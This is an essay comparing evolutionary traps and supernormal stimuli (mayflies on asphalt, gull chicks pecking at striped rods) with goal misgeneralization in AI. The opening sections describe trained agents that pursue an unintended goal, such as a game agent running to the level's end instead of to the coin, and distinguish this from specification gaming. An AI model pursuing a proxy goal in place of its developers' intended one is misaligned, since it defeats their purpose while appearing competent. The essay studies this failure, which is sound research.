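# Evolutionary traps, supernormal stimuli and environmental mismatch as analogues of goal misgeneralization

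## Cues, fitness and trained goals: the basic ideas

Some mayflies lay their eggs on dry asphalt roads, where the eggs die. Mayflies find water by the way its surface reflects light, and asphalt reflects light as water does.

In an evolutionary trap, a formerly reliable cue now leads animals to choose an option that lowers their fitness although a better one is available. Artificial intelligence researchers have described a similar failure, called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system remains capable in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. Some of these researchers draw the comparison with evolution themselves. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of both failures. The biological side is older and better documented.

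### What selection acts on

Natural selection occurs when animals of one species vary, offspring inherit part of that variation, and some variants leave more surviving young than others. The traits of those variants then become more common in the next generation. The Price equation, a formula from population genetics, describes this change exactly. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring, or of copies of its genes, to later generations.

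This works even if the animal knows nothing about fitness. Suppose female mayflies differ in how strongly a certain kind of reflected light attracts them. As long as that light comes only from water, the strongly attracted females lay more of their eggs where eggs can hatch, and their daughters inherit the attraction. After enough generations, nearly every mayfly goes to the light. The attraction spreads because it is correlated with having more surviving young, and no mayfly needs a mental representation of a pond or of how many grandchildren it will have.

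Even an animal with a far better brain could not choose by fitness directly. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, point out that the consequences of a choice often lie in the future. A bird that settles in a wood in spring cannot observe how many of its chicks will live through the summer, so it has to rely on something it can perceive now, such as the density of the shrubs. A cue is a perceptible feature of the world that an animal uses to decide what to do, and it is usually only indirectly connected to the reason selection favoured the choice.

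A proxy is something an agent tracks or pursues that is distinct from the outcome selected for but was correlated with it in past conditions. The term is broader than "cue" because it covers things an animal pursues as well as things it perceives. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 review, describes evolved psychology as a set of if–then rules and gives the taste for sweetness as its example: if food tastes sweet, then eat it at once. Sweetness is the cue, and eating sweet things is the pursuit. The rule does not mention survival, but where food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, eating sweet things was a good proxy for getting enough calories.

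One proxy can also depend on another. The light is a proxy for water, and water is a proxy for a place where young survive. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, describe aquatic insects whose larvae thrive in ponds without fish and die in ponds with them, so an insect of this kind can correctly identify water and still lose its brood.

### Strong responses and harmful ones

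A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. The standard example is the herring gull, whose chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* (2015) recounts that the chicks responded more strongly to a false beak with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one.

A stimulus counts as supernormal because of the strength of the response it triggers, whether or not that response is harmful. A chick that pecks at an experimenter's painted beak for a minute loses only a little time. The response becomes harmful when the exaggerated object replaces something the animal needs. Water is the main natural source of horizontally polarized light, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly in a horizontal plane. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017)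 reports that asphalt, solar panels and dark glass polarize a larger share of the sunlight they reflect than natural water does. Aquatic insects therefore prefer these surfaces to nearby rivers and lakes. The eggs they lay there die, so the surfaces are evolutionary traps as well as supernormal stimuli.

Traps can arise without exaggerated cues. For example, endangered bark beetles feed and lay eggs in piles of timber that people later collect and mill. The timber attracts them in the ordinary way, and only the outcome has changed. Robertson and colleagues regard exaggerated cues as a common way for traps to form, but "supernormal" refers to the strength of an animal's response, and "trap" refers to the harm that response does to the animal.

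### How the terms nest

An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap that concerns the choice of habitat. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, named the wider class after noticing that the same thing can go wrong with any behavioural or life-history decision an animal bases on cues. Mate choice is a well-known example. Male giant jewel beetles recognise females by size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, describe how the males mobbed discarded brown beer bottles with rows of small bumps around the base and ignored fertile females nearby. This is an evolutionary trap but not an ecological one, because it concerns mate choice rather than habitat.

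The definition of a trap requires that a better option be available, so an animal that fares badly everywhere in a ruined landscape is not trapped. To demonstrate a trap, Robertson and Blumstein require evidence that animals prefer the bad option and that those acting on this preference survive or reproduce less well than those that take other options. They also recognize a weaker form, the "equal-preference" trap, in which animals do not distinguish the bad option from the good one and pick either. Preference is harder to show than the difference in survival or reproduction. Birds may crowd into a poor wood only because dominant birds have driven them out of a better one, so Robertson and Hutto do not accept population density as evidence of preference.

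Two boundaries of the concept are less clear. The first is between traps and deception. A mimic also exploits an animal's reliance on cues, but the mimic sends the misleading signal itself, whereas Robertson and colleagues describe traps as unintended by-products of environmental change. People can also set traps on purpose, and Robertson and colleagues' paper is largely about doing so to control pests. The second boundary is the kind of change required. Schlaepfer and colleagues wrote of environments that humans have altered suddenly. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing allow rapid change from any source, and Robertson and Hutto hold that recent change is likely but not strictly necessary, because a small trap in a large good habitat exerts so little selection that it could persist for a long time. The looser definition seems better for a comparison with machines, because what matters there is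 that the cue no longer reliably predicts the outcome, whatever the cause.

Evolutionary mismatch, the broadest of these terms, means reduced fitness or wellbeing because a trait evolved in an environment different from the present one. Lloyd and colleagues describe it using a trait T, the environment E1 in which T evolved, and another environment E2 in which T does harm that it did not do in E1. For the insects, T is attraction to surfaces that polarize light. In E1 the only such surfaces are water, while in E2 they also include solar panels.

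Lloyd and colleagues define mismatch broadly enough to include cases that are not traps. Birds on remote islands often evolve to be fearless of mammalian predators, which is disastrous when such predators arrive, but the birds have not preferred a worse option to a better one. Their fearlessness may never have been useful, and may only have been a neutral trait that selection didn't remove. Traps require the old response to have been an adaptation, so Lloyd and colleagues treat them as a subtype of mismatch. They also count harm to welfare that barely affects fitness, such as a disease of late life.

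An ecological trap is one kind of evolutionary trap, and an evolutionary trap is a severe behavioural mismatch. Robertson and Blumstein reserve the word "trap" for the worst disagreements between cues and outcomes, where animals may prefer what serves them worst. Animals also make the opposite error of failing to use a resource that is better than it looks, and *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) considers the two errors together.

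*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (2016) defines mismatch without reference to harm, as environmental change that leaves a trait unable, or less able, to produce the effects for which selection favoured it. This definition usually covers the same cases as the harm-based one, but the two can differ when a trait stops doing its old job and the organism is no worse off. The harm-based definition suits the study of traps because traps are defined by lowered fitness.

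### Policies, rewards and goals

In AI, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, real or simulated, and acts in them. Its policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. The policy is typically a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the best-known examples of goal misgeneralization, developers specify a reward, which is a score for what happens. During training, the agent acts repeatedly, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward shapes the policy but doesn't have to appear inside it, much as fitness shaped the mayfly. Developers can train an agent in only a limited number of situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that shaped a policy, or an evolved trait, and those in which it later operates.

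Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays capable after a distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It differs from a capability failure, in which the system acts incompetently after the shift and pursues no goal well. The standard example of goal misgeneralization is a video-game agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still runs skilfully to the far end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built this agent and described it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They distinguish the intended objective R, the reward the agent was supposed to maximize, from the behavioural objective R′, the different reward it appears to optimize in the new setting. During training, the two agree closely enough that pursuing R′ earns a high score on R.

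The words "appears to" are deliberate. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires to pursue it. This makes the comparison with insects easier, because a definition that required an inner plan would exclude the mayfly and perhaps some of the trained agents.

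They also separate goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the developers wrote the wrong reward and the system exploits the flaw. In goal misgeneralization the reward can be correct, but training did not determine which of several goals the system would learn. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable, in the new setting, of doing what its developers wanted. This looks much like the biologists' requirement that a better option be available, since both definitions exclude a creature or program that could not have done better.

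### How the concepts arose

The experimental study of cues took shape in the 1930s and 1940s, largely through the work of the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behaviour always responds to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. Male sticklebacks in more than 20 territories attacked models with a red belly much more intensely than models without one, and the accuracy of the model's shape made little difference. In David Lack's experiments, robins attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Tinbergen also coined the phrase "supernormal stimulus" for dummies that provoke a stronger response than the real object.

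Tinbergen thought that sign stimuli governed only innate responses, and that learned responses depended on much richer combinations of features. Later retellings tend to omit this restriction. He cited an experiment in which a male cichlid fish reared alone would court a silvery ball, but males reared among their own kind courted no model, however accurate. He admitted that the evidence was relatively scanty, but the distinction is still relevant to any comparison with AI, because an AI's policy is learned.

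The term "ecological trap" dates from 1972, when Dwernychuk and Boag applied it to ducks that nested among gulls on lake islands in Alberta. The gulls kept other egg-eaters away, so the eggs did well, but duckling survival fell to zero as the number of nesting gulls approached 500 pairs. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman introduced the term "evolutionary trap" in 2002. When Robertson and Hutto checked the published cases against strict criteria in 2006, they still found only a few solid examples of ecological traps. By 2019, a literature search by Robertson and Blumstein had found 594 papers, 43 of which together demonstrated evolutionary traps in 100 species.

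According to *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (2023), biologists of the modern synthesis, the mid-century union of Darwinism and genetics, discussed mismatch under the name "adaptive lag", and the idea came to be called "mismatch" only in the late 1980s.

Goal misgeneralization is the newest of these terms. Langosco, Koch and their co-authors called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure" in the first version of their paper, circulated in 2021, and adopted the current name from Shah and colleagues in 2022. Langosco and colleagues also remark that humans, though selected for genetic fitness, tend to care more about food or love than about maximizing the number of their descendants.

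### The question

By definition, the biological and artificial failures share four features: a process that favours whatever scores well, a proxy that used to correlate with the score, a changed world, and behaviour that remains orderly after the change. Other parts of the comparison are doubtful. Selection has no intentions, so "the intended goal" has no exact counterpart in a mayfly. Selection also works on populations over generations, while training adjusts one policy. The word "goal" may be the hardest part to match. A mayfly over a road flies and lands well and lays its eggs normally, and it is not obvious whether this is competent pursuit of the wrong goal or a simple response triggered by the wrong object.

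## Why selection makes animals rely on cues

A female frog often leaves the pond soon after laying her eggs. If the pond dries early and the tadpoles die, she never finds out, so she is unlikely to choose a deeper pond next time. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives this as an example of a choice whose outcome the animal cannot observe.

Even an animal that stayed to see how many of its offspring survived would have trouble learning from the result. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, considers giving a simulated animal a large reward for each surviving offspring. The animal would first have to do many unrewarded things, some of them several times, and it is unlikely to hit on the whole sequence by chance. A real parent also sees only a few such results in its life, and each one depends on thousands of earlier choices. Working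 out the consequences of each choice in advance would take better senses, a larger brain and more time, and a bird that took that time when a shadow passed over would sometimes be killed by a predator.

As with the mayflies, selection overcomes these difficulties because frogs that inherit a preference for better ponds leave more young, even though no frog sees the result of its choice.

### When a cue is worth following

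Cues are sometimes wrong, and attending to them takes time and energy, so selection does not favour using every cue available. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* draws on the "flag model" from *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009), in which animals should use a cue mainly when it is reliable and the best action would be uncertain without it.

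In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens give a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between two options and would be right 70% of the time by always going left. A signal is then worth following if it is right 80% of the time, but not if it is right only 60% of the time. In *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, McLinn and Stephens add the signal's cost as a third variable.

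Both parts of the condition help explain which cues animals ignore. Where a warm winter did not predict an early spring, birds time their breeding by day length and ignore temperature. Island birds' lack of fear fits the other part, because with no mammalian predators around, the best action was nearly certain even without a cue.

Dunlap and Stephens bred fruit flies for dozens of generations while pairing an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know without training, the results supported the hypothesis that how reliable an association was for an animal's ancestors affects what the animal can learn.

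Selection may not favor following a cue even if the cue is reliable on average. Draghi, a biologist who models the evolution of flexible responses, points out that responding to an informative cue can be harmful if a whole generation makes the same mistake. Suppose the number of animals following a cue is multiplied by 1.2 in nine generations out of ten and by 0.1 in the tenth, when the cue misleads them all. The average multiplier is above 1, but growth compounds across generations, so after ten generations only about half the original number remain. In Draghi's model, movement between populations can overcome this problem.

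### Setting the threshold

Many cues come in degrees. A rustle in the grass may be loud or soft, and both wind and predators produce rustles of varying loudness. The animal needs a threshold above which it runs. Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions based on noisy signals, shows where the threshold should lie. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, apply it to prey that must either run or go on foraging. There are four possible combinations, each with a payoff V:

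| | Dangerous (D) | Safe (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Run (R) | V_DR: the animal probably escapes | V_SR: it loses feeding time |
| Forage (F) | V_DF: it probably dies | V_SF: it feeds undisturbed |

In a dangerous situation, running is better than foraging by V_DR − V_DF, which is the cost of missing a predator. In a safe situation, running is worse by V_SF − V_SR, the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability of danger before any signal arrives, and let P(x|D) and P(x|S) be the probabilities of a signal of strength x in dangerous and safe situations. The animal should run when the expected benefit of running exceeds the expected cost. The two are equal at the threshold, where

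P(x|D)/P(x|S) = [(1 − p)/p] × [(V_SF − V_SR)/(V_DR − V_DF)].

The left-hand side measures how strongly the signal points to danger. The right-hand side is how strong that evidence must be. This threshold rises when predators are rare or false alarms are harmful, and falls when missing a predator is very harmful.

Trimmer and colleagues set p at 0.1 and let safe and dangerous signals follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The left-hand side is then e^(2x − 2). Suppose a missed predator is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. The right-hand side is then (0.9/0.1) × (1/9) = 1. The two sides are equal when x is 1, so the animal should run from any signal above 1.

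In 1,000 encounters, 900 of them safe, this animal runs needlessly about 143 times and fails to run from about 16 of the 100 predators. Most of its runs are false alarms. If each false alarm is a loss of one unit, the animal's errors add up to a loss of about 286 units. It would lose 900 units if it never ran, and the same if it always ran. Without the signal, it would therefore have no reason to prefer either action, and in the flag model a cue is most valuable in that situation.

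The best threshold depends heavily on how harmful each kind of error is and how often encounters are dangerous. If missing a predator is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about −0.2, and the animal should run in 58% of safe situations. Evolutionary theorists call this the smoke detector principle, because a well-set smoke alarm also goes off for burnt toast. If missing a predator is still nine times as harmful as a false alarm but only one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 3.4, and the animal does best by ignoring roughly nine predators out of ten.

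Now suppose hikers start visiting the animal's habitat. They are harmless, but they look somewhat like predators, with signals averaging 1. Half of their signals are above the threshold, so the animal runs from half the hikers it meets. Before the hikers came, it ran from only 16% of the harmless things it met. If hikers looked exactly like predators, it would run from 84% of them.

### How harmless newcomers cause deaths

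An animal that flees needlessly loses a meal. Trimmer and colleagues show how these seemingly minor losses can add up to deaths, using a model in which the threshold for fleeing depends on the animal's energy reserves.

In their model, an animal has between 1 and 10 units of reserves. In each period it either forages and gains a unit or hides and loses one. At 10 units it produces an offspring, using up 6 units, and at zero it starves. In the baseline version, an animal that runs from a predator always escapes, and one that forages while a predator is present always dies.

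The payoffs are now measured in the offspring an animal can still expect, instead of being arbitrary numbers. V(i) is that expected number for an animal with reserves i. An animal that fails to run from a predator loses V(i − 1), all the offspring it could have expected if it had run. An animal that runs when there is no predator loses V(i + 1) − V(i − 1), the difference between having fed and having hidden. Each value depends on the others, so Trimmer and colleagues recalculate the values and thresholds repeatedly until they stop changing. The resulting threshold falls as reserves rise, so a well-fed animal runs from fainter signals than a hungry one does. An animal with one unit of reserves left always forages, because hiding would kill it.

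Trimmer and colleagues then add a harmless species without changing the thresholds. The prey run and hide more often, so their reserves fall. Hungry prey take greater risks to feed, and the original predators catch more of them. The prey's average lifespan drops, even though the new species kills none of them and none starve. The loss is greatest when the new species looks just like a predator, but it can be large even when the species' mean signal lies halfway between safe and dangerous.

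Reproduction suffers more than survival because animals can survive for a long time on low or middling reserves without reaching the 10 units they need to breed. Trimmer and colleagues also ran a version in which the newcomers, like human settlers, kill half of the predators. Over a certain range of newcomer numbers, the prey lived longer than before but left fewer offspring.

These results come from a simple model, and the sizes of the effects depend on its assumptions. Field studies that Trimmer and colleagues cite fit the general pattern. Animals in places with many ecotourists tend to be in poorer condition, and in one study fewer chicks of the hoatzin, a South American bird, survived to leave the nest. Trimmer and colleagues add that some observations confirm a less obvious prediction of the model, that tourists who do no direct harm can cause deaths by making animals hide less from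 their real predators.

### Evolved rewards in simulated agents

The animal described so far inherits a fixed response to a signal, but many animals also learn, and a learner needs an internal way to mark some results as better than others. Selection can shape behaviour without any such internal marker. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulate agents with no rewards or learning objectives, whose behaviour changes only through reproduction, mutation and natural selection. But when agents do learn, selection can also act on what they find rewarding.

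David Ackley and Michael Littman built the classic simulation of this in 1991, in *Interactions between learning and evolution*. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network turned the agent's perceptions into movement and changed through learning. The evaluation network turned the same perceptions into a number for how good the situation was. Agents inherited this network, and it stayed fixed for life. If the number rose after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat that move in similar circumstances, and if it fell, less likely. Ackley and Littman did not specify what counted as good. Agents whose evaluations led them to food and safety had more offspring, which inherited those evaluations with small mutations.

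Populations that both learned and evolved outlived the others, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests, few of their settings and no code. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone 1,015, and those with evolution alone 837. Agents that moved at random lasted 864.

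The ranking matches the original, but the numbers are weak evidence for the value of inherited evaluations. Adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps, and evolution without learning did slightly worse than random movement. Evolution needs many generations, so 2,000 steps may be too few. In their longest runs, which lasted more than three million steps, Ackley and Littman reported an effect they called shielding. Once agents had inherited good actions, a bad evaluation network did little harm, because the agents already behaved well without learning. Selection against bad evaluations was then weak, so they could persist. An agent's success therefore doesn't show that its inherited standard of what is good is right.

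Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which inherited reward would be best for a given learner. For each of a range of possible reward functions, they simulated many lives in which an agent learns from that reward in an environment drawn from a distribution. A separate fitness function scores each life, and the optimal reward is the one whose agents have the highest average fitness. One candidate rewards fitness itself, so the optimal reward does at least as well as that one and may do better.

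In one experiment, an agent's fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could not see a worm until it reached the worm's location. It also planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

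Singh and colleagues compared rewards that combined eating with novelty, meaning actions the agent had not recently taken in the same place. Over 200 sampled environments, agents rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms, while agents that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward put far more weight on novelty (0.989) than on eating (0.147), and its agents ate an average of 408.7 worms.

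Their other experiment involved two boxes in different corners of a grid. A closed box held food, but the agent had to eat as soon as it opened the box, or the food escaped. In one condition the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best ones rewarded a hungry agent more for opening a box than for being in most other hungry states. Agents with these rewards "played" with the empty boxes, learned the way between them, and were ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions led agents to open the boxes even more often, but these agents did not take the time to eat.

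Such rewards help because the agent is limited. Singh and colleagues note that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead to the best behaviour if the agent lived long enough in a stable world and had an adequate way of learning. They cite a similar result by economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best by maximizing its expected number of descendants, but an agent without that understanding can do better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex.

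Singh and colleagues showed that a limited learner can achieve higher fitness by pursuing a proxy than by pursuing fitness itself. Because they found their rewards by computer search rather than by simulating evolution, their work leaves open how often natural selection finds the best proxy.

### Optimal in one environment

In the worked example, a threshold of 1 was the best possible before the hikers came. Their arrival made it a bad threshold, though the animal had not changed. The failure therefore does not show that selection had worked badly.

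The same is true of the evolved rewards, because Singh and colleagues define the best reward relative to a particular distribution of environments. If the worm always reappeared in the same corridor, the reward for novelty would keep sending the agent down the two empty ones. Further learning would not solve this because, as Bailey points out, an agent with a fixed reward can adapt only by finding other ways to meet the same objective. Bailey's own simulated agents did abandon a behaviour that was rewarding at first and harmful in the end, but they could do so because parents passed on rewards adjusted by their own experience.

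Being well adapted to the old environment can make an animal do worse in a new one. Trimmer and colleagues found that harmless newcomers resembling predators could do the most damage to prey that had easily told safe situations from dangerous ones. Such prey had made few mistakes before, but they fled from the newcomers even more often.

Selection also produces rules that were never the best available, as it did with the shielded evaluation networks. An animal's failure in a new environment therefore doesn't show whether its rule was the best available in the old one. Determining that requires evidence of how well the rule worked there.

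A better rule might have worked in both environments. In the hikers' case, the animal would have needed some way to tell hikers from predators, perhaps by smell. Trimmer and colleagues' results suggest that this ability matters more than the threshold. In one of their examples, a common newcomer cut reproductive success by about 75%, and the loss was still more than 60% after the thresholds had evolved to suit the new conditions. But before there were any hikers, a sense of smell that only confirmed what the animal could already see would have brought no benefit. If maintaining it reduced reproductive success at all, selection would have worked against it.

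## Supernormal stimuli: what the experiments found

An animal that runs from every signal above a threshold will sometimes run from the wrong thing. Sometimes the wrong thing even triggers the response more effectively than the right one, although the threshold rule doesn't require this. Most of the evidence comes from biologists who built dummies, showed them to animals and counted the responses.

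Their best-known subject is the herring gull chick, which pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, prompting the parent to regurgitate food. The experiments on this behaviour are textbook classics, but Tinbergen's first experiment did not produce the result that textbooks report.

### The red spot

Before Tinbergen made any models, the German ornithologist Goethe had shown chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one with the red spot painted over in yellow. Tinbergen reports that two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red spot and 26 times at the other, while two from an incubator pecked 115 times at the first and 32 at the second. Goethe also noticed that chicks pecked at cherries and red rubber soles.

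Tinbergen had tested only four chicks, but he thought the result proved beyond doubt that the spot triggered pecking. To find out whether the spot had to be red and whether its position mattered, he made cardboard heads with yellow beaks and put patches of various colours in various places on them. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one.

Tinbergen published this result in Dutch in 1948 and later attributed it to a mistake in his method. He had shown the chicks the red-patched model more often than any other, which gave them more chances to lose interest in it, and he adjusted his data to allow for this. According to a report by John Whitfield for *Nature*, quoted in Talpa's *The red spot*, the adjustment was a correction factor that Tinbergen stopped mentioning in later accounts.

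When Tinbergen left Leiden for Oxford, he left behind data sheets and the models, according to Machteld, a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate. Ten Cate compared the surviving summary of the data with everything Tinbergen later wrote about the experiment. In a 2009 essay, he reported sizeable discrepancies in when and how Tinbergen had done the work and what the outcome had been. Tinbergen eventually described an experiment he had never carried out, in which the chicks saw every model equally often.

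Published accounts show the drift. Tinbergen (1955), in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, told Dutch readers that his 1948 model tests had shown that chicks peck at all red objects. Two years later, Collias and Collias introduced their study of Franklin's gulls with the conclusion that the sight of the red spot stimulates herring gull chicks to feed. The caption to a modern textbook figure, Macmillan's *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern*, credits Tinbergen with showing that the red dot is the critical component.

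Some of ten Cate's students then suggested repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of the original models. They first showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done. The chicks did not peck most at red, and their interest in that model fell disproportionately. When the researchers instead showed all the models equally often, as Tinbergen had said he did, the chicks pecked most at red, and the other models kept the same order as before.

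Tinbergen was therefore right about red, although his own data had not shown it. Delius and Thompson (1970) reported independent evidence for this in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*. They put chicks one to three days old in a small arena with two lit panels, one red and one green, and recorded which panel each chick approached. In their first experiment, the chicks chose red in 49 of 64 trials, and changing the red light's brightness hardly affected its attraction. This supports a general preference for red but is weaker evidence about the bill spot, because the chicks were approaching a panel rather than begging from a bill.

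The re-analysis is stronger evidence against the idea of a fixed instinct that produces the same response every time. A chick a few days old pecks less at a model it has seen often, so the number of pecks depends on the chick's recent experience as well as the model's features. Any ranking of the models therefore depends on how often and in what order the experimenter shows them.

### A striped rod

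Ten Cate's re-analysis of the patch colours does not affect the claim that a dummy can outdo a real gull's head, which comes from a different experiment. In that experiment, reported in 1950, Tinbergen and his student Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and found that a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The most effective object was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip and no head attached.

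Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test their result statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it in a close relative of the herring gull whose adults have the same red spot. She worked on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel with 31 incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old on average, that had never seen a parent. Each chick saw a card model of an adult's head in profile, a red rod 3 mm thick with three white stripes, and a third model described below. On average, chicks pecked at the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds and at the head 17.1 times.

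The effect is real, at about 27%, but smaller than the rod's fame might suggest, since the card head also worked well. The card head was also flat, and in Ross-Smith's tests with chicks that had spent some time with their parents, the heavier (and so probably older) ones pecked less at flat models and more at solid models and real heads. This suggests that experience of real gulls makes chicks less responsive to cardboard models. Among inexperienced chicks, though, the rod's advantage grew over the first two days of life.

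Exaggerating the stimulus increased the response only up to a point. Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks rods of seven thicknesses. The pecking rate rose from 13.3 for a 1 mm rod to 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm.

The rod differs from a gull's bill in four ways: it is striped, red all over, long and thin. She then tested these features by adding them to the card head, one at a time in one experiment and three at a time in another. Each experiment used 22 chicks, and the numbers are mean pecks in 30 seconds.

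| Feature | Card head with only this feature added | Card head with the other three features |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Unaltered card head, same experiment* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Striped red rod, same experiment* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The stripes had the largest effect. Adding them raised the rate by nearly seven pecks, and leaving them out lowered it more than leaving out anything else. Red had the second-largest effect, although adding red alone did not raise the rate by a statistically significant amount. Length and thinness, which make the rod look odd beside a gull, made little difference. When Ross-Smith let chicks choose between a plain red strip and one with three white stripes, they almost completely ignored the plain one.

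In the first column, the features' effects are also roughly additive. The four separate gains over the unaltered head total about 11 pecks, close to the rod's gain of 10.5.

In the second column, the unaltered head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ross-Smith suspects that the chicks in this experiment pecked more overall because they saw so many attractive models. Tinbergen had warned in 1948 that a weak dummy shown too soon after a strong one might draw more responses because of the excitement the strong one had caused, though Ross-Smith did give her chicks fairly long breaks. The same design of card head drew 10, 17 and 20 pecks in three experiments, so calling the rod supernormal is safe as a statement about its rank in a particular set of tests, but much less safe as a statement about how strongly a chick will respond to it.

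### Why would a chick prefer a rod?

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the answer lay in the chick's first view of its parent. A hatchling crouching in the nest may see the bill from below, where it looks narrow and its red spot looks long. On this account, the rod exaggerates something the chick actually sees.

Ross-Smith's third model, which showed the underside of an adult's head, was a test of this. If Tinbergen and Perdeck were right, chicks should have preferred it to the profile, but they pecked at it 16.2 times, against 17.1 for the profile. They did aim better at the underside, missing the spot with 11% of their pecks compared with 19% for the profile, where the eye often distracted them. A more serious problem is that the explanation accounts for a preference for long, thin things, when length and thinness hardly mattered. It also explains little about the white stripes beyond the contrast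 they add.

The simpler idea that chicks like the rod because it has the colour of the bill also doesn't easily explain the stripes, since no gull's bill has white stripes like these.

Ross-Smith favours the explanation that chicks take the rod for food. Parents on Flat Holm feed their young chicks reddish, segmented ragworms, among other things, and a thin red rod with pale bands looks rather like one. In her feeding trials, chicks tended to choose items that were striped, red or thin. She also cites Conover and Miller, who found in 1981 that chicks gave peeping calls to models of heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods. They took this to mean that the chicks saw the rods as food.

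An obvious objection is that a worm has many segments, yet the chicks showed no overall preference for a strip with stripes along its whole length over one with only three stripes. Ross-Smith replies that parents regurgitate food in a tangled mass, so a chick may need to recognise a worm from the few segments it can see. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. She accepts that her results cannot rule out the preference being an accidental by-product of how the chick's nervous system works. The next step would be a general account, independent of worms or bills, of how animals extend a response from familiar stimuli to new ones.

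If the food explanation is right, the standard description of the experiment is slightly wrong. The rod would be a dummy worm instead of an exaggerated bill, and comparing the rod with the head would mean comparing a feeding response with a begging response. Testing whether the rod is supernormal would then require comparing it with a worm.

Results from other species add to the doubts about any explanation based on one bill. For *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman (1962) moved cardboard heads in front of wild chicks in North Carolina for a minute at a time. A long, thin bill drew 20.7 pecks, against 26.8 for a bill of normal shape. With only nine chicks the difference was not significant, but there was no sign of the preference for long, thin bills that Tinbergen and Perdeck had found in herring gulls. Quine and Cullen (1964) report in *The Pecking Response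 of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* that Arctic tern chicks pecked more at red, blue and silver than at orange, yellow, green, black or white. The adults have red bills and often carry small silvery fish, which might explain the preference for red and silver. The preference for blue is harder to explain. Herring gull chicks share it, and Delius and Thompson call its function mysterious. They wondered whether it could harm chicks on cliffs, which look out over a blue sea, though a chick's avoidance of edges probably protects it.

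### Eggs

Experiments with eggs came before the beak models. Koehler tested in the field how ringed plovers recognise their eggs and nests, and he and Zagarus published the first results in 1937, according to Laven (1940). In the same year, Tinbergen and Booy reported how herring gulls responded to wooden eggs.

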